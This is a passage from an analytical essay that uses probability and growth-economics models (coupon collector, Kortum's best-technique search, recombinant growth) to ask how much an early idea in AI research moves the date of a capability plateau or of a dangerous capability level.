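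Forethought separately estimates how much hardware could improve. Silicon chips could do about 200 times more operations per joule than they do now, but the physical limit is much higher. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and an operation erases perhaps ten bits. That allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times today's figure of about 10¹³. Computers that avoided erasing information might go further. If early improvements to silicon somehow kept the industry on silicon permanently, the hardware ceiling would be about 15,000 times lower than it could have been.

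The number of chips could also grow, by about 300,000-fold with energy captured on Earth and a billion times more with all the sun's output. These figures come from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and they leave out regulation, cost and other human constraints. Because gains in software, chip design and chip numbers multiply, AI could keep becoming more capable for a long time after a field exhausts its software ideas.

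### How long it would take

The 700-fold gain in training efficiency since 2019 is about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold gap closes in log(100,000)/log(2.5) years, or about twelve and a half. The pace is uncertain too, so the table gives the time in whole years for the range Cunningham and colleagues list, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

| Improvement still to come | At 1.5-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year | At tenfold a year |
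|---|---|---|---|
| 300-fold | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 100,000-fold | 28 | 13 | 5 |
| Trillion-fold | 68 | 30 | 12 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 700-fold figure is for a small model, while the 100,000-fold gap is for reaching human ability, and progress on the two may not go at the same pace. Steady progress has also required research effort to grow about threefold a year, which human researchers alone can't sustain for 30 years.

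MacAskill and Moorhouse instead give two scenarios for the next decade. In the moderate scenario, they assume training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, and that efficiency keeps improving as they grow. Efficiency then rises about 1,000-fold, which leaves AI 100 times less efficient than people. In the rapid scenario, AI speeds up its own software research and efficiency rises a billion-fold, which would make AI 10,000 times more efficient than people.

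### Dangerous levels below the ceiling

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as today's. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the field gets there in about seven and a half years, at practically the same time whether the ceiling is a billion or 10¹⁵ times today's efficiency. On the S-shaped curve, even the lower ceiling would slow growth at the 1,000-fold mark by only one part in a million. If somebody finds a method early that doubles efficiency, and the field keeps that lead, the dangerous level arrives about nine months sooner, even if the discovery leaves the ceiling unchanged.

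The height of the ceiling matters much more if it is close to the dangerous level, because an approach that nobody else would have tried could then determine whether AI ever reaches that level.

The timing of an AI advance matters partly because other developments do not shift with it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI sped up AI research, the outcome would depend on whether defensive capabilities arrived before offensive ones and whether institutions could keep up. For example, AI that predicts how attackers might use biological weapons would help if it came before AI that helps build them. Safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because safety is harder to measure. But they think faster progress could also push governments to act.

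MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the technology of the last hundred years arriving in ten, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They also expect some problems to arrive before AI is good enough to help solve them.

Bostrom's conjecture is compatible with all of this. He writes that even if people eventually obtain every important capability, the results may depend on the order in which the technologies come. Ord gives the simplest case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The curve of progress keeps its shape and ceiling, but each year brings what would have been a decade of advances, and Ord thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers.

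## When an early idea brings the plateau forward

Premise 4 is that the date on which a field finds its last idea does not depend on when it found the others. If only premise 4 fails, an early find brings the field to the same ceiling sooner. How much sooner depends on what the other researchers do next.

Three simple models, each with a fixed pool of ideas, cover most of the possibilities. In the first, each idea turns up in its own time, independently of the others. In the second, researchers stop looking for an idea once someone has it and move on to the next. In the third, the field uses only its best technique, so a better find replaces an earlier one.

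### When each idea has its own clock

Suppose a pool holds 100 ideas and people find each one after a random wait that averages five years. The waits are independent, so finding one idea doesn't change how long the others take. However long an idea has gone unfound, it still takes another five years on average. A field might work like this if each idea needed a different specialist, or if people searched without coordination and kept rediscovering what others already knew.

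Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a customer who buys packets until she has one of every coupon inside. Barak-Pelleg, Berend and Kolesnik (2020), in *Maximum of Exponential Random Variables, Hurwitz’s Zeta Function, and the Partition Function*, give the standard result: with n kinds of coupon she needs, on average,

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

packets. They also study a version in which each kind of coupon arrives at random times of its own, which is the model here. For 100 ideas the sum in brackets is 5.19. Multiplying it by the five-year wait gives 25.9 years until the last discovery.

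Most of that time is spent waiting for the last few ideas. At the start, 100 searches are running, so one of them succeeds within about 18 days. At the end, only one search is still running, and it takes five years. The field finds half its ideas in 3.4 years and 90 of them in 11.3, but the 99th takes until year 20.9. The results of Barak-Pelleg and colleagues imply that the wait for the last idea is the longest wait between discoveries about 52% of the time.

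If the field is given one of the 100 ideas at the start, chosen at random, it finds the last of the other 99 after an average of 25.89 years instead of 25.94. The plateau comes earlier by 5/100 of a year, or about 18 days. The shift is so small because the early find changes the plateau date only if that idea would otherwise have come last. The chance of that is one in a hundred, and when it happens the plateau comes five years earlier on average.

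The 18 days is therefore an average, with many days saved in a few cases and none in the rest. Luck also moves the plateau date far more than the early find does. The date has a standard deviation of about 6.4 years, so comparing even hundreds of real fields would not reveal an 18-day shift.

On average, the extra find brings the plateau forward by five years divided by the number of ideas still to find. That is under two days when 1,000 ideas remain, six months when ten remain, and two and a half years when two remain.

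### A shrinking lead and a lasting date shift

The early find brings the plateau forward by 18 days on average, and every earlier level by the same amount. It saves the field the average 18-day wait for its first idea. Either way, the field then has 99 ideas left to find, and its prospects are the same because the time already spent searching doesn't affect how long the next idea takes.

The lead, by contrast, shrinks over time. After t years, the chance that nobody would yet have found the idea without the early advance is e^(−t/5), which is also the average lead, measured in ideas.

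| Years since the early find | Ideas found without it | Average lead, in ideas | Average date shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 days |
| 5 | 63.2 | 0.37 | 18 days |
| 10 | 86.5 | 0.14 | 18 days |
| 20 | 98.2 | 0.02 | 18 days |
| 30 | 99.8 | 0.002 | 18 days |

After 20 years, the two fields would know almost the same things, even if the early find still put one of them 18 days ahead. Progress by then is so slow that 18 days of it adds very little, so a small lead in knowledge doesn't show that the date shift has shrunk.

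Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, get the same pattern in a model of AI agents that help with research. Ideas are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only the lower ones but pick them faster or more cheaply. If agents take many of the low apples partway through and people then resume picking, the number left is permanently smaller than if people had worked alone. On a chart of the logarithm of that number, the agents' work moves the line down without changing the slope of people's later progress. People keep a fixed head start, even though the number of apples it represents keeps shrinking.

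Finding many ideas early can bring the plateau forward only modestly. If agents immediately found a random 30 of the 100 ideas in the own-clock model, the plateau would come after 24.2 years instead of 25.9, because people would still have to wait for the slowest of the other 70 to be found.

So a finite pool of ideas does not guarantee the same plateau date. Here the ideas are equally hard, research effort is constant, and premises 1 to 3 all hold, but the plateau still comes earlier. The shift is close to zero only under a further assumption, such as that the ideas differ greatly in difficulty, the field grows, or the field uses only its best technique.

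### Easy ideas rarely come last

Suppose that a pool holds only two ideas, an easy one with an average wait of one year and a hard one with an average wait of 20. *Notes on Example 2.1* (2020), a short teaching note on probability, sets out how to find the average time until both have arrived. One adds the wait for whichever comes first to the wait for the one that remains. The first arrives after 20/21 of a year. With probability 20/21 it is the easy idea, and the hard one takes another 20 years. With probability 1/21 it is the hard idea, and the easy one takes another year. The total is

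20/21 + (20/21 × 20) + (1/21 × 1) = 20.05 years

If the field gets the easy idea at the start, it still has to wait 20 years for the hard one, so the plateau comes only about 17 days sooner. If it gets the hard idea instead, it has to wait only a year for the easy one, and the plateau comes 19 years sooner.

With two ideas, if the one found early has an average wait of a years and the other b years, the early find would otherwise have come last with probability a/(a + b). When that happens, finding it early brings the plateau forward by a years on average, so the average shift over all cases is a²/(a + b). If one idea is 20 times as hard to find as the other, finding it early therefore moves the plateau date 400 times as far, on average, as finding the easier one early.

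With more ideas, the gap becomes much larger. Suppose that 50 easy ideas have an average wait of one year and 50 hard ones have an average wait of nine. The field finds the last idea after about 40 years. On average, getting a hard idea at the start brings that date forward by 66 days, while getting an easy one brings it forward by a few thousandths of a second. The easy idea makes so little difference because it changes the date only if the field would otherwise have found it after all 50 hard ones. No real date is that precise, but the shift is certainly too small to matter.

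Early finds also tend to be easy. In this pool, the first idea found is an easy one nine times out of ten. If a discovery came early, there is therefore some reason to think it had little effect on the plateau date, unless the people who made it were unusually well placed to find something hard.

Project managers face a similar problem. They often plan with a network of tasks in which some cannot start until others finish, and speeding up a task shortens the project only if that task is on the longest path. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks*, a paper on scheduling when task lengths are uncertain, defines a path's criticality index as the probability that the path takes at least as long as every other path. A task's index is the sum of the indices of all paths that contain it. In the own-clock model, each idea is its own path, so each of the 100 equally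 hard ideas has an index of 1%. In the pool with two ideas, the easy one has an index of about 5% and the hard one about 95%.

An early and fairly easy idea would matter a great deal if the field could not start looking for the other 99 until it had found that one. Finding it at once would bring the plateau forward by its whole five-year wait, even though the pool would hold the same 100 ideas. An idea's effect on the plateau date therefore depends on how many other ideas depend on it, as well as on how hard it is to find.

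### When researchers move on to the next idea

In the own-clock model, finding the easy idea early has little effect because the people looking for it never help with the hard one. If a single team instead looks for the two ideas one after the other, it needs 21 years on average. Given the easy idea at the start, the team goes straight to the hard one and finishes a year sooner on average, compared with 17 days sooner in the own-clock model.

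This can be generalised. Suppose that finding everything in the pool takes a fixed total amount of research effort and that everyone always works on something that nobody has found. If an early find saves the other researchers E researcher-years, then

date shift of the plateau = E ÷ number of researchers at the plateau date

Saving 100 researcher-years brings the plateau forward by a tenth of a year, or 37 days, if the field then has 1,000 researchers, and by about 17 hours if it has 50,000.

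How much sooner the plateau arrives depends on how many researchers would have been working at the end, not on the size of the field when the early idea was found. The researchers who would have worked on that idea start on the next one, those who would have done the next one start on the one after, and so on down the list, so the work the field avoids is the last 100 researcher-years.

An early idea therefore brings the plateau forward by less time in a growing field, even if researchers put all the time it saves into the remaining ideas. The table shows this for a pool that takes 100,000 researcher-years to empty, in a field that starts with 1,000 people and gets an early idea that saves 100 researcher-years.

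| Yearly growth of the field | Years until the plateau | Researchers at the plateau date | Date shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 37 days |
| 20% | 16 | 19,000 | 2 days |
| Threefold | 4.3 | 111,000 | 8 hours |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate that research effort in AI has grown roughly threefold a year, though much of that is computing power rather than people. At that growth rate, this rule implies that an early idea's date shift falls by two thirds every year. A find worth 37 days immediately is worth 12 days a year later and less than half a day after four years.

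An early idea therefore brings forward the levels AI reaches before the plateau by more than it brings forward the plateau itself. In the row with 20% growth, the field has about 2,800 researchers when it has used 10,000 of its 100,000 researcher-years. The level it has reached by then comes 13 days sooner, while the plateau comes 2 days sooner. If AI becomes dangerous well below the ceiling, the relevant shift is in the date it reaches the dangerous level.

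#### How much effort an early idea saves

The hard part of applying the rule is estimating E, the effort that other people no longer have to spend. E is often less than the effort the idea took. If a laboratory finds the idea early by moving 100 researcher-years away from other searches in the same pool, it has only changed the order in which the field finds ideas, and E is zero. E is the full 100 only if the finder's effort came from outside the pool or the idea arrived by luck. If rivals are already most of the way to the same idea, early publication saves them only the remaining work. But if five groups were each about to spend 100 researcher-years on the idea without knowing about the others, publishing it could save 500.

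If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so that λ in Jones's growth equation is 0.75, a field with 50 times as many people makes only about 19 times as much progress. An idea that would have taken the field of 1,000 people 37 days to find would then take the field of 50,000 about two days, rather than 17 hours. The shift still shrinks as the field grows, but more slowly.

#### Can researchers direct their search?

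Researchers can move on only if they can choose what to look for. Cunningham and Shetty assume that the chance of finding an apple does not depend on which apples people have already picked. They acknowledge that real people can direct their attention, but say it isn't clear whether this would change the model's implications much.

With 100 equally hard ideas, whether researchers repeat earlier finds greatly changes the plateau date but not how far an early find moves it on average. A coupon collector needs about 519 packets to get all 100 coupons, and 419 of them contain a coupon she already has. Researchers who search without direction waste effort in the same way. If they always looked for something new, they would need only 100 successful searches and, at the same rate of searching, would empty the pool in five years instead of 26. In either case, an early find saves them one search on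 average, or 18 days.

Direction makes the shift more reliable, however. Undirected researchers have a 1% chance of saving about five years and a 99% chance of saving nothing. Directed researchers save about one search's worth of work whichever idea they get early. With direction, an early easy idea also brings the plateau forward a little, because the field saves the effort of finding it. In the pool of 50 easy and 50 hard ideas, an early easy idea would save a directed field a ninth as much effort as an early hard one, but would save an undirected field practically nothing.

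Real fields probably lie somewhere in between. A chip design specialist freed from one problem may be of little help with another in mathematics, and some problems cannot use more people. If the last idea in the pool needs a skill that only a few people have, freeing thousands of others does not bring it forward. If the field is waiting for computing power, saved research effort may not bring the plateau forward at all.

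### When only the best technique counts

So far, every idea has added to the field's level. In many areas, though, people use one technique at a time and replace it when they find a better one. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) sets out an early version of the search model in the 1997 article *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. In that model, researchers draw techniques from a distribution, and a draw counts as progress only if it beats every earlier one. In the 1994 version, the distribution never changes.

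Suppose the field draws ten techniques a year, each with a quality that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the ceiling. Before the first draw, a researcher finds a technique of quality 0.95. Each later draw has a 5% chance of beating it, so the field takes 20 draws, or two years, on average to find something better. It would have found that better technique without the early find too, so from then on its best technique is the same in both cases.

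Two years is only an average. The early find has a 60% chance of still being the best after one year, 36% after two, 8% after five and 0.6% after ten. The average lead shrinks even faster, to about 0.05 after one year, 0.016 after two and 0.001 after five, because the field without the early find is also improving.

In this model the date shift disappears along with the lead, at least for levels above the early find.

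| Quality reached | Average wait without the early find | Average wait with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 year | none |
| 0.95 | 2 years | none |
| 0.99 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 100 years |

If the plateau date is when the field reaches 99% of its ceiling, it does not move. Premise 4 holds here without any outside clock because the early find contributes nothing to later draws.

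#### The theorem behind it

This does not depend on all qualities being equally likely. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Jones proves a general result about the best of many draws. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a single draw beats quality x, and let Z be the best quality after K draws. Z is below x only if all K draws are, which has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. From this, Jones shows that as K grows, the quantity

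K × F̄(Z)

settles down to a random number with an average of 1, and that the chance that it exceeds any value m approaches e^(−m). In other words, after K draws the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/K, give or take some luck. Jones compares this to the weather. If the climate isn't changing and you have K days of temperatures, the chance that today is the hottest so far is about 1 in K.

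Jones points out that the theorem also covers distributions with an upper limit, and gives the uniform distribution as an example. A fixed pool of ideas with a ceiling is one of these distributions. When all qualities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, F̄(Z) is the distance between the best technique found so far and the ceiling, which is about 1% after 100 draws and about 0.1% after 1,000.

In the 2021 version of *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones describes K × F̄(Z) as a measure of "luck relative to trend" and adds that on average the luck cancels out. In the example of the early find, the technique's quality stays at 0.95 while the trend rises. After one draw, K × F̄(Z) is 0.05, so the field has been very lucky. If 0.95 is still the best after 20 draws, the quantity is 1, and the field is at the average. If it is still the best after 100 draws, the quantity is 5 and the field has been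 unlucky, which happens to fewer than one field in a hundred.

The better an early find is, the longer the field takes to beat it. At ten draws a year, a technique that only one draw in 10,000 beats would remain the best for 1,000 years on average. An early find of 0.995 would take the field past 99% of the ceiling immediately instead of after ten years, and finding the best technique early would end the search. So in the best-only model, an early idea leaves the plateau date unchanged only if it is below the plateau. That is a safe assumption for most ideas, since few are the best a field will ever have.

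#### What the number of breakthroughs can show

Kortum wanted to explain why the number of scientists and engineers in American industry had grown so much over three decades while patents on American inventions had stayed roughly flat. In Kortum's model, the tenth idea has a one in ten chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. On average, the first 100 ideas produce about 5.2 improvements and the next 900 produce only 2.3 more. The number of researchers therefore has to keep growing for improvements to continue at a steady rate.

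Kortum notes that this holds for every continuous distribution of techniques, so it would hold with or without a ceiling. A field close to its ceiling and a field without one would expect the same number of breakthroughs from the same number of draws, and only the size of the breakthroughs would differ. In the field with a ceiling, each improvement would tend to be smaller than the last. In the Pareto distribution, which Kortum prefers, each breakthrough is the same percentage improvement on average, however far the field has come.

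Economists disagree about whether breakthroughs come at a steady rate. Jones cites evidence that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, and argues that this favours a model in which researchers test combinations of existing ideas, whose number grows far faster than the number of researchers. Kortum counted only patents on research done in the United States, and says the count would have risen if it had included foreign ones. Neither answer would settle whether a ceiling exists, because in these models the rate of breakthroughs reflects how fast the number of draws is growing, not how much room is left above the best draw.

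#### Is the distribution really fixed?

The result that the early find leaves no trace depends on the distribution never changing. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the 1997 article, explains that with a fixed distribution and a constant number of researchers, improvements become rarer and rarer and growth falls towards zero. The note objects that real researchers learn from the state of the art and stop looking for things worse than what they have. According to the note, the full 1997 model allows for this by letting the distribution improve as people do more research. That model therefore does not have a fixed pool of ideas.

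Kortum says he left successes that create general knowledge out of the 1994 model for simplicity, and that they would be natural to include. If an early find did shift the distribution from which later techniques are drawn, it could still have an effect after a better technique replaced it, because the replacement might have come sooner as a result.

### Which model fits AI research

AI research has features of all three models. The best public record of how its ideas combine is probably the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Cunningham and Shetty count 77 successive records between May 2024 and April 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average of about 4% per record. Most of the gain therefore came from many improvements that stacked up, which the best-only model does not allow. Improvements also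 stacked up when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune a similar program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster.

A competition like this favours ideas that build on earlier ones, since each entrant starts from the previous record. An idea that only worked with a completely different design would have to beat all the accumulated improvements at once, so it might never appear in the record. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer was a change of design of this kind.

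Within a single component, better ideas normally replace earlier ones. One of the largest gains in the speedrun came from Muon, a new optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts a model's connection strengths during training. Muon cut the training time by 21%, and several developers of much larger models have adopted it. If somebody finds a better optimiser, it will probably replace Muon, and from then on the timing of Muon's discovery will make little difference to the level of the field. Similarly, in Kortum's model, each of many kinds of goods has its own best technique, and overall productivity is an average across them. An early idea would have no lasting effect on a component that people keep improving, but its effect could last in one that they never return to.

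The difficulty of the ideas in the speedrun also varies widely. Cunningham and Shetty contrast Muon, which came from original research, with changes such as lowering one setting from 30 to 15. They describe the AI systems' contributions at the time as relatively shallow, with gains of about 1% each. Anyone could have found the new setting by trying a few values, so finding it early would have saved little effort and would almost never have changed when the field found its last idea. Finding Muon early would have been more likely to bring that date forward.

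Growth probably does more than either of these to shrink the date shift in AI. But if investors lose interest as returns fall, the field could be much smaller at its plateau than at its peak. The shift would then be larger, because the researcher-years saved would be divided by fewer researchers. If only 100 researchers remained, saving 100 researcher-years would bring the plateau forward by a year, compared with 37 days for a field of 1,000.

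Whether that could happen depends partly on who does the research. AI systems that can do most of the work might continue cheaply after most people had left. If they did as much research as 50,000 people, the same saving would again bring the plateau forward by about 17 hours. But if they couldn't find the last few ideas, the plateau date would depend on how many people were still looking for them, and finding one of those ideas early could bring it forward by years.

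## Pools that refill as knowledge grows

Premise 3 is that finding the early idea adds nothing to the stock. All three models in the last section include this assumption, and for many ideas it looks false. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and the wine press, as Jones observes in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, so nobody could have invented it before those existed. Programmers build new applications out of existing libraries, and chemists search for drugs by varying and recombining known structures, as the economist Teng notes. If discoveries lead to further discoveries, an early idea might raise the ceiling. Whether it does depends on how many ideas each discovery makes possible, and on whether someone else would have made it anyway.

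### Counting a pool that refills

Suppose researchers could find any of 100 ideas today, and that each idea they find opens up m new ones on average. This refill number m is zero in a fixed pool. If it is 0.8, the first 100 ideas open up 80 more, those 80 open up 64, and so on. Starting from P ideas, the field eventually finds

P × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = P/(1 − m)

ideas, which is 500 when P is 100 and m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the field has no ceiling.

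Suppose a laboratory finds one of the 100 ideas early. Its follow-ups also become available early, and so do theirs, but all of them were already among the 500, so the ceiling doesn't change. If the laboratory instead finds an idea that nobody else would ever have found, the field gains that idea, 0.8 direct follow-ups on average, 0.64 follow-ups to those, and so on. This raises the ceiling by 1/(1 − m), or five ideas.

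So premise 3 can fail without changing the conclusion. Each discovery adds to what researchers could find next, but when m is below 1 the full list of ideas is still finite, and it already included any idea that others would have found. The ceiling depends on premise 2, and refilling makes an error in that premise matter more, because an idea that others would not have found raises the ceiling by five ideas instead of one.

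This assumes that each idea opens up a fixed set of follow-ups, regardless of who finds it or when. If follow-ups depend on somebody happening to notice them, two histories could end with different totals through luck alone. If the number of follow-ups per idea follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, the total typically falls about 100 ideas above or below 500, and the effect of a single early idea would be too small to notice against that variation.

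### How the lead changes

Let c be the yearly chance of finding any given idea, and suppose research effort is constant, so that c is too. Each find removes one idea from those available and adds m, which changes the number available by m − 1. A field that is ahead by L ideas therefore has (m − 1)L more ideas available than it would otherwise have had, and finds c(m − 1)L more of them a year. In symbols,

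dL/dt = (m − 1)cL

so a lead of one idea becomes e^((m−1)ct) after t years. With c = 0.2, which is the five-year average wait from the last section, the lead after ten years is as follows.

| Refill number | Ceiling, starting from 100 ideas | Lead if others would have found the idea | Lead if nobody else would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 3 |
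| 1.2 | none | 1.49 | 4.0 |

If others would have found the idea anyway, the lead shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1. After 50 years, the lead is 0.14 ideas if m is 0.8 and 7.4 ideas if m is 1.2.

The date shift hardly depends on m. In all four cases the field starts with 100 ideas available and finds them at a rate of 20 a year, so an extra idea puts it one-twentieth of a year ahead, or about 18 days. The lead and the rate of discovery then change by the same factor, so the field stays about 18 days ahead. After ten years with m at 0.8, it is 0.67 ideas ahead and finds 13.4 a year, and with m at 1.2 it is 1.49 ideas ahead and finds 29.8 a year.

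Refilling therefore makes the plateau come much later but doesn't change how far an early idea shifts its date. A fixed pool of 100 ideas reaches 99% of its ceiling after 23 years, while a refilling pool with m = 0.8 takes 115 years. An early find that others would have made brings both dates forward by 18 days. If research effort grows, c grows with it and the shift shrinks, as in the last section, even in a field whose lead in ideas keeps growing.

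### A lead that fades although there is no ceiling

In a field with no ceiling, an early idea can create a permanent lead that shrinks as a share of the field's discoveries. When m = 1, the lead stays at one idea forever, but the field finds 20 ideas a year, so the lead is 0.5% of its discoveries after ten years and 0.05% after a hundred.

The same thing happens in Jones's growth equation, which has no ceiling for any value of β, the number that measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 1, each unit of research effort raises the level by a fixed amount. Suppose a field at level 1 gets a 10% boost from an idea that took no effort. Once its cumulative effort has grown tenfold, the field is at 10.1 instead of 10, so its lead is still 0.1 but has shrunk from 10% to 1%.

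Other values of β change the absolute lead a great deal but the percentage very little.

| β | Level after ten times the effort, without the boost | Absolute lead by then | Percentage lead by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 1.2% |

For any β above zero, multiplying cumulative effort by ten divides a small percentage lead by ten. This happens because the boost is equivalent to a fixed amount of effort, which becomes a smaller share of the total as effort accumulates. The 10% lead lasts only when β is exactly zero.

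How quickly this happens depends on how fast effort grows. If effort grows by 3% a year, which is typical of a mature industry, cumulative effort takes about 78 years to rise tenfold. If effort triples every year, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate for AI, the same rise takes about two years.

### Ideas made from other ideas

So far the refill number has been constant. Economists who study growth through combinations of ideas have a reason to think it rises, because each new idea has more to combine with as a field accumulates ideas. The eleventh idea adds ten new pairs, and the 101st adds 100.

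Suppose researchers test every pair of ideas and one pair in 100 yields a useful new idea. The refill number is then about 0.1 when the field knows ten ideas, 1 when it knows 100 and 10 when it knows 1,000. Leaving luck aside, a field that starts with 40 ideas finds about 15 more and stops, because it runs out of untested pairs before the refill number reaches 1. A field that starts with 50 stops at about 90, and one that starts with 51 never stops. In this example, one idea from outside removes the ceiling for a field that starts with 50, but not for a field that starts with ten, which still stops, or for one that starts with 1,000, which never would have stopped.

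Once a field has passed the threshold, growth in a process like this is slow at first and then very fast. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of research on combining ideas, describes a 2019 model with this pattern, in which random combinations of two, three or more components occasionally produce a new one. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman, who built the model, offer it as a possible explanation of the industrial revolution. In such a process, getting an idea early matters most when the field has few ideas. If each pair of ideas has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a new idea in any year, a field with ten ideas waits 22 years on average for the next one, and a field with 100 waits 74 days. If the next idea came at once, the field would reach every later level 22 years sooner in the first case and 74 days sooner in the second.

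However, a growing field soon has too many pairs of ideas to test them all, since 1,000 ideas form about half a million pairs. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better ones. He argues that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn the abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's model as an equation. Let H be the number of new combinations a year and J the amount spent on research. Researchers spread the money evenly over the combinations, and each one works out with a probability π that rises with the money spent on it. Then

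new useful ideas per year = H × π(J/H)

Having more combinations helps when they are scarce. Once their number, H, is very large, each one gets so little money that its chance of success is proportional to J/H, where J is the field's total spending. Multiplying that chance by H combinations cancels H, so the number of useful ideas depends only on J, and the refill number no longer matters. If researchers can test 1,000 pairs a year and one in 100 works, they find ten ideas a year whether they have half a million pairs to choose from or a billion.

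In Weitzman's model, the effect of an early idea depends on how many combinations are left to try. While combinations are scarce, the idea opens up new ones and its lead can grow. Once they are plentiful, the idea only adds to a stock of combinations that the field will never finish trying, so the field is ahead by just that one idea, or about 37 days if it finds ten ideas a year. This lead is permanent on a fixed budget, but on a growing budget the lead in days shrinks.

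Ideas also make an economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on research. If a country always spends the same share of its income on research, part of the lead grows with the economy, so a small percentage gain lasts. This effect matters less for a single research field, whose budget usually depends on investors or governments and only loosely on what the field has already found.

Tsur and Zemel also show that unlimited combinations don't guarantee unlimited growth. In their version, people choose how much to spend on research. An economy keeps growing only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future and the economy starts with enough capital. Otherwise it stops doing research while many combinations remain untried. The capital an economy needs depends on how much it already knows. If more knowledge lowers the requirement, as one would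 expect, an early idea could push an economy just short of the threshold into lasting growth. It would have a smaller effect on an economy far from the threshold.

### Jones's cookbook

Jones found it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combinations ended up playing so little part in Weitzman's growth rate, and built a theory in which they continue to matter. In his theory, researchers evaluate ingredients, and a recipe either includes an ingredient or doesn't, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and a 21st doubles that. Each recipe's quality is drawn at random from the same fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe for each good.

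The pace of progress follows from the last section's result that, after K draws, the next one has a chance of about 1/K of beating the best so far. Suppose the distribution has a thin tail, in which the chance that a recipe beats quality x is e^(−θx). Setting this equal to 1/K gives a best quality of

ln K/θ = N × ln 2/θ

so each new ingredient raises the best quality by the same amount, 0.69/θ. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage rate, so does quality.

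Many familiar distributions have tails of the right thickness for this pattern. With a bell curve, quality grows at half the rate of the number of ingredients. Thicker tails, such as those that arise when the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, make growth keep accelerating. Thinner tails slow it. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life expectancy, quality rises by only the same absolute amount each year, even if the number of recipes doubles with every new ingredient.

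An early idea in this theory can be a recipe or an ingredient. Suppose a field has ten ingredients, and therefore 1,024 possible recipes, and somebody stumbles on a recipe so good that only one in a million beats it. The field will typically match it on its own once it has evaluated about 20 ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year, that takes 23 years, and afterwards the early recipe makes no difference.

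The gain from adding an ingredient early lasts longer, because the cookbook stays twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If researchers then add ingredients at the pace they would have kept anyway, the best recipe stays 0.69/θ better forever. That is a 10% lead with ten ingredients and a 1% lead with 100. Jones also allows for past work making new ingredients easier to evaluate. The lead in ingredients then grows, but more slowly than the number of ingredients, so the percentage lead still fades.

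In Jones's theory, the pool never refills. He considered letting each new idea become an ingredient, which would make the number of recipes grow even faster than 2^N, but decided against it because progress would still be limited by how fast people can evaluate recipes. Progress never ends because the tail of the distribution has no end, so premise 1 is the one that fails. The theory also answers the objection to fixed distributions that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. The smartphone was always in Jones's distribution, but researchers reach its ingredients late.

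Having a huge number of recipes does not remove the ceiling. If all qualities between zero and a ceiling of 1 are equally likely, as in the last section's example, seven ingredients make enough recipes for the best one to come within about 1% of the ceiling. Combining ingredients helps a field with a ceiling reach it sooner. Jones sets bounded distributions aside as "not especially interesting from a growth standpoint". That is reasonable for explaining two centuries of growth, but it means that his theory is no evidence that a given research field lacks a ceiling.

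The theory also requires people to evaluate a number of recipes that doubles with every ingredient. If the number evaluated only grew in proportion to the number of researchers, quality would rise by equal amounts each year and the growth rate would fall towards zero. Jones replies that people can throw out bad combinations almost at once, much as chess grandmasters often find the best move without going through millions of others. He also points to the growth in patents, which his theory predicts. Between 1950 and 1990, before changes in the law made patents harder to compare over time, the number granted rose in 121 of 129 technology classes, by 3.6% a year on average.

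The first reply is plausible for chicken ice cream but much less plausible for a training method whose value becomes clear only after an expensive experiment. Weitzman's limit on processing seems to describe that kind of field better.

### Searching among combinations

Some economists think AI could ease this limit by predicting which combinations are worth testing. According to Jones, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) avoids runaway growth by assuming that extra combinations eventually stop leading to extra ideas. Under that assumption, an idea that arrives when a field has few combinations can lead to others, while one that arrives late adds little beyond itself.

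The same three economists later took a narrower view in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl 2023). They argue that AI in science mostly searches fixed spaces, such as the space of possible molecules, and that a model of combining ideas might suit AI closer to human-like general intelligence. In the three years since, AI systems have taken over part of AI research itself, so the earlier model may now fit that field better.

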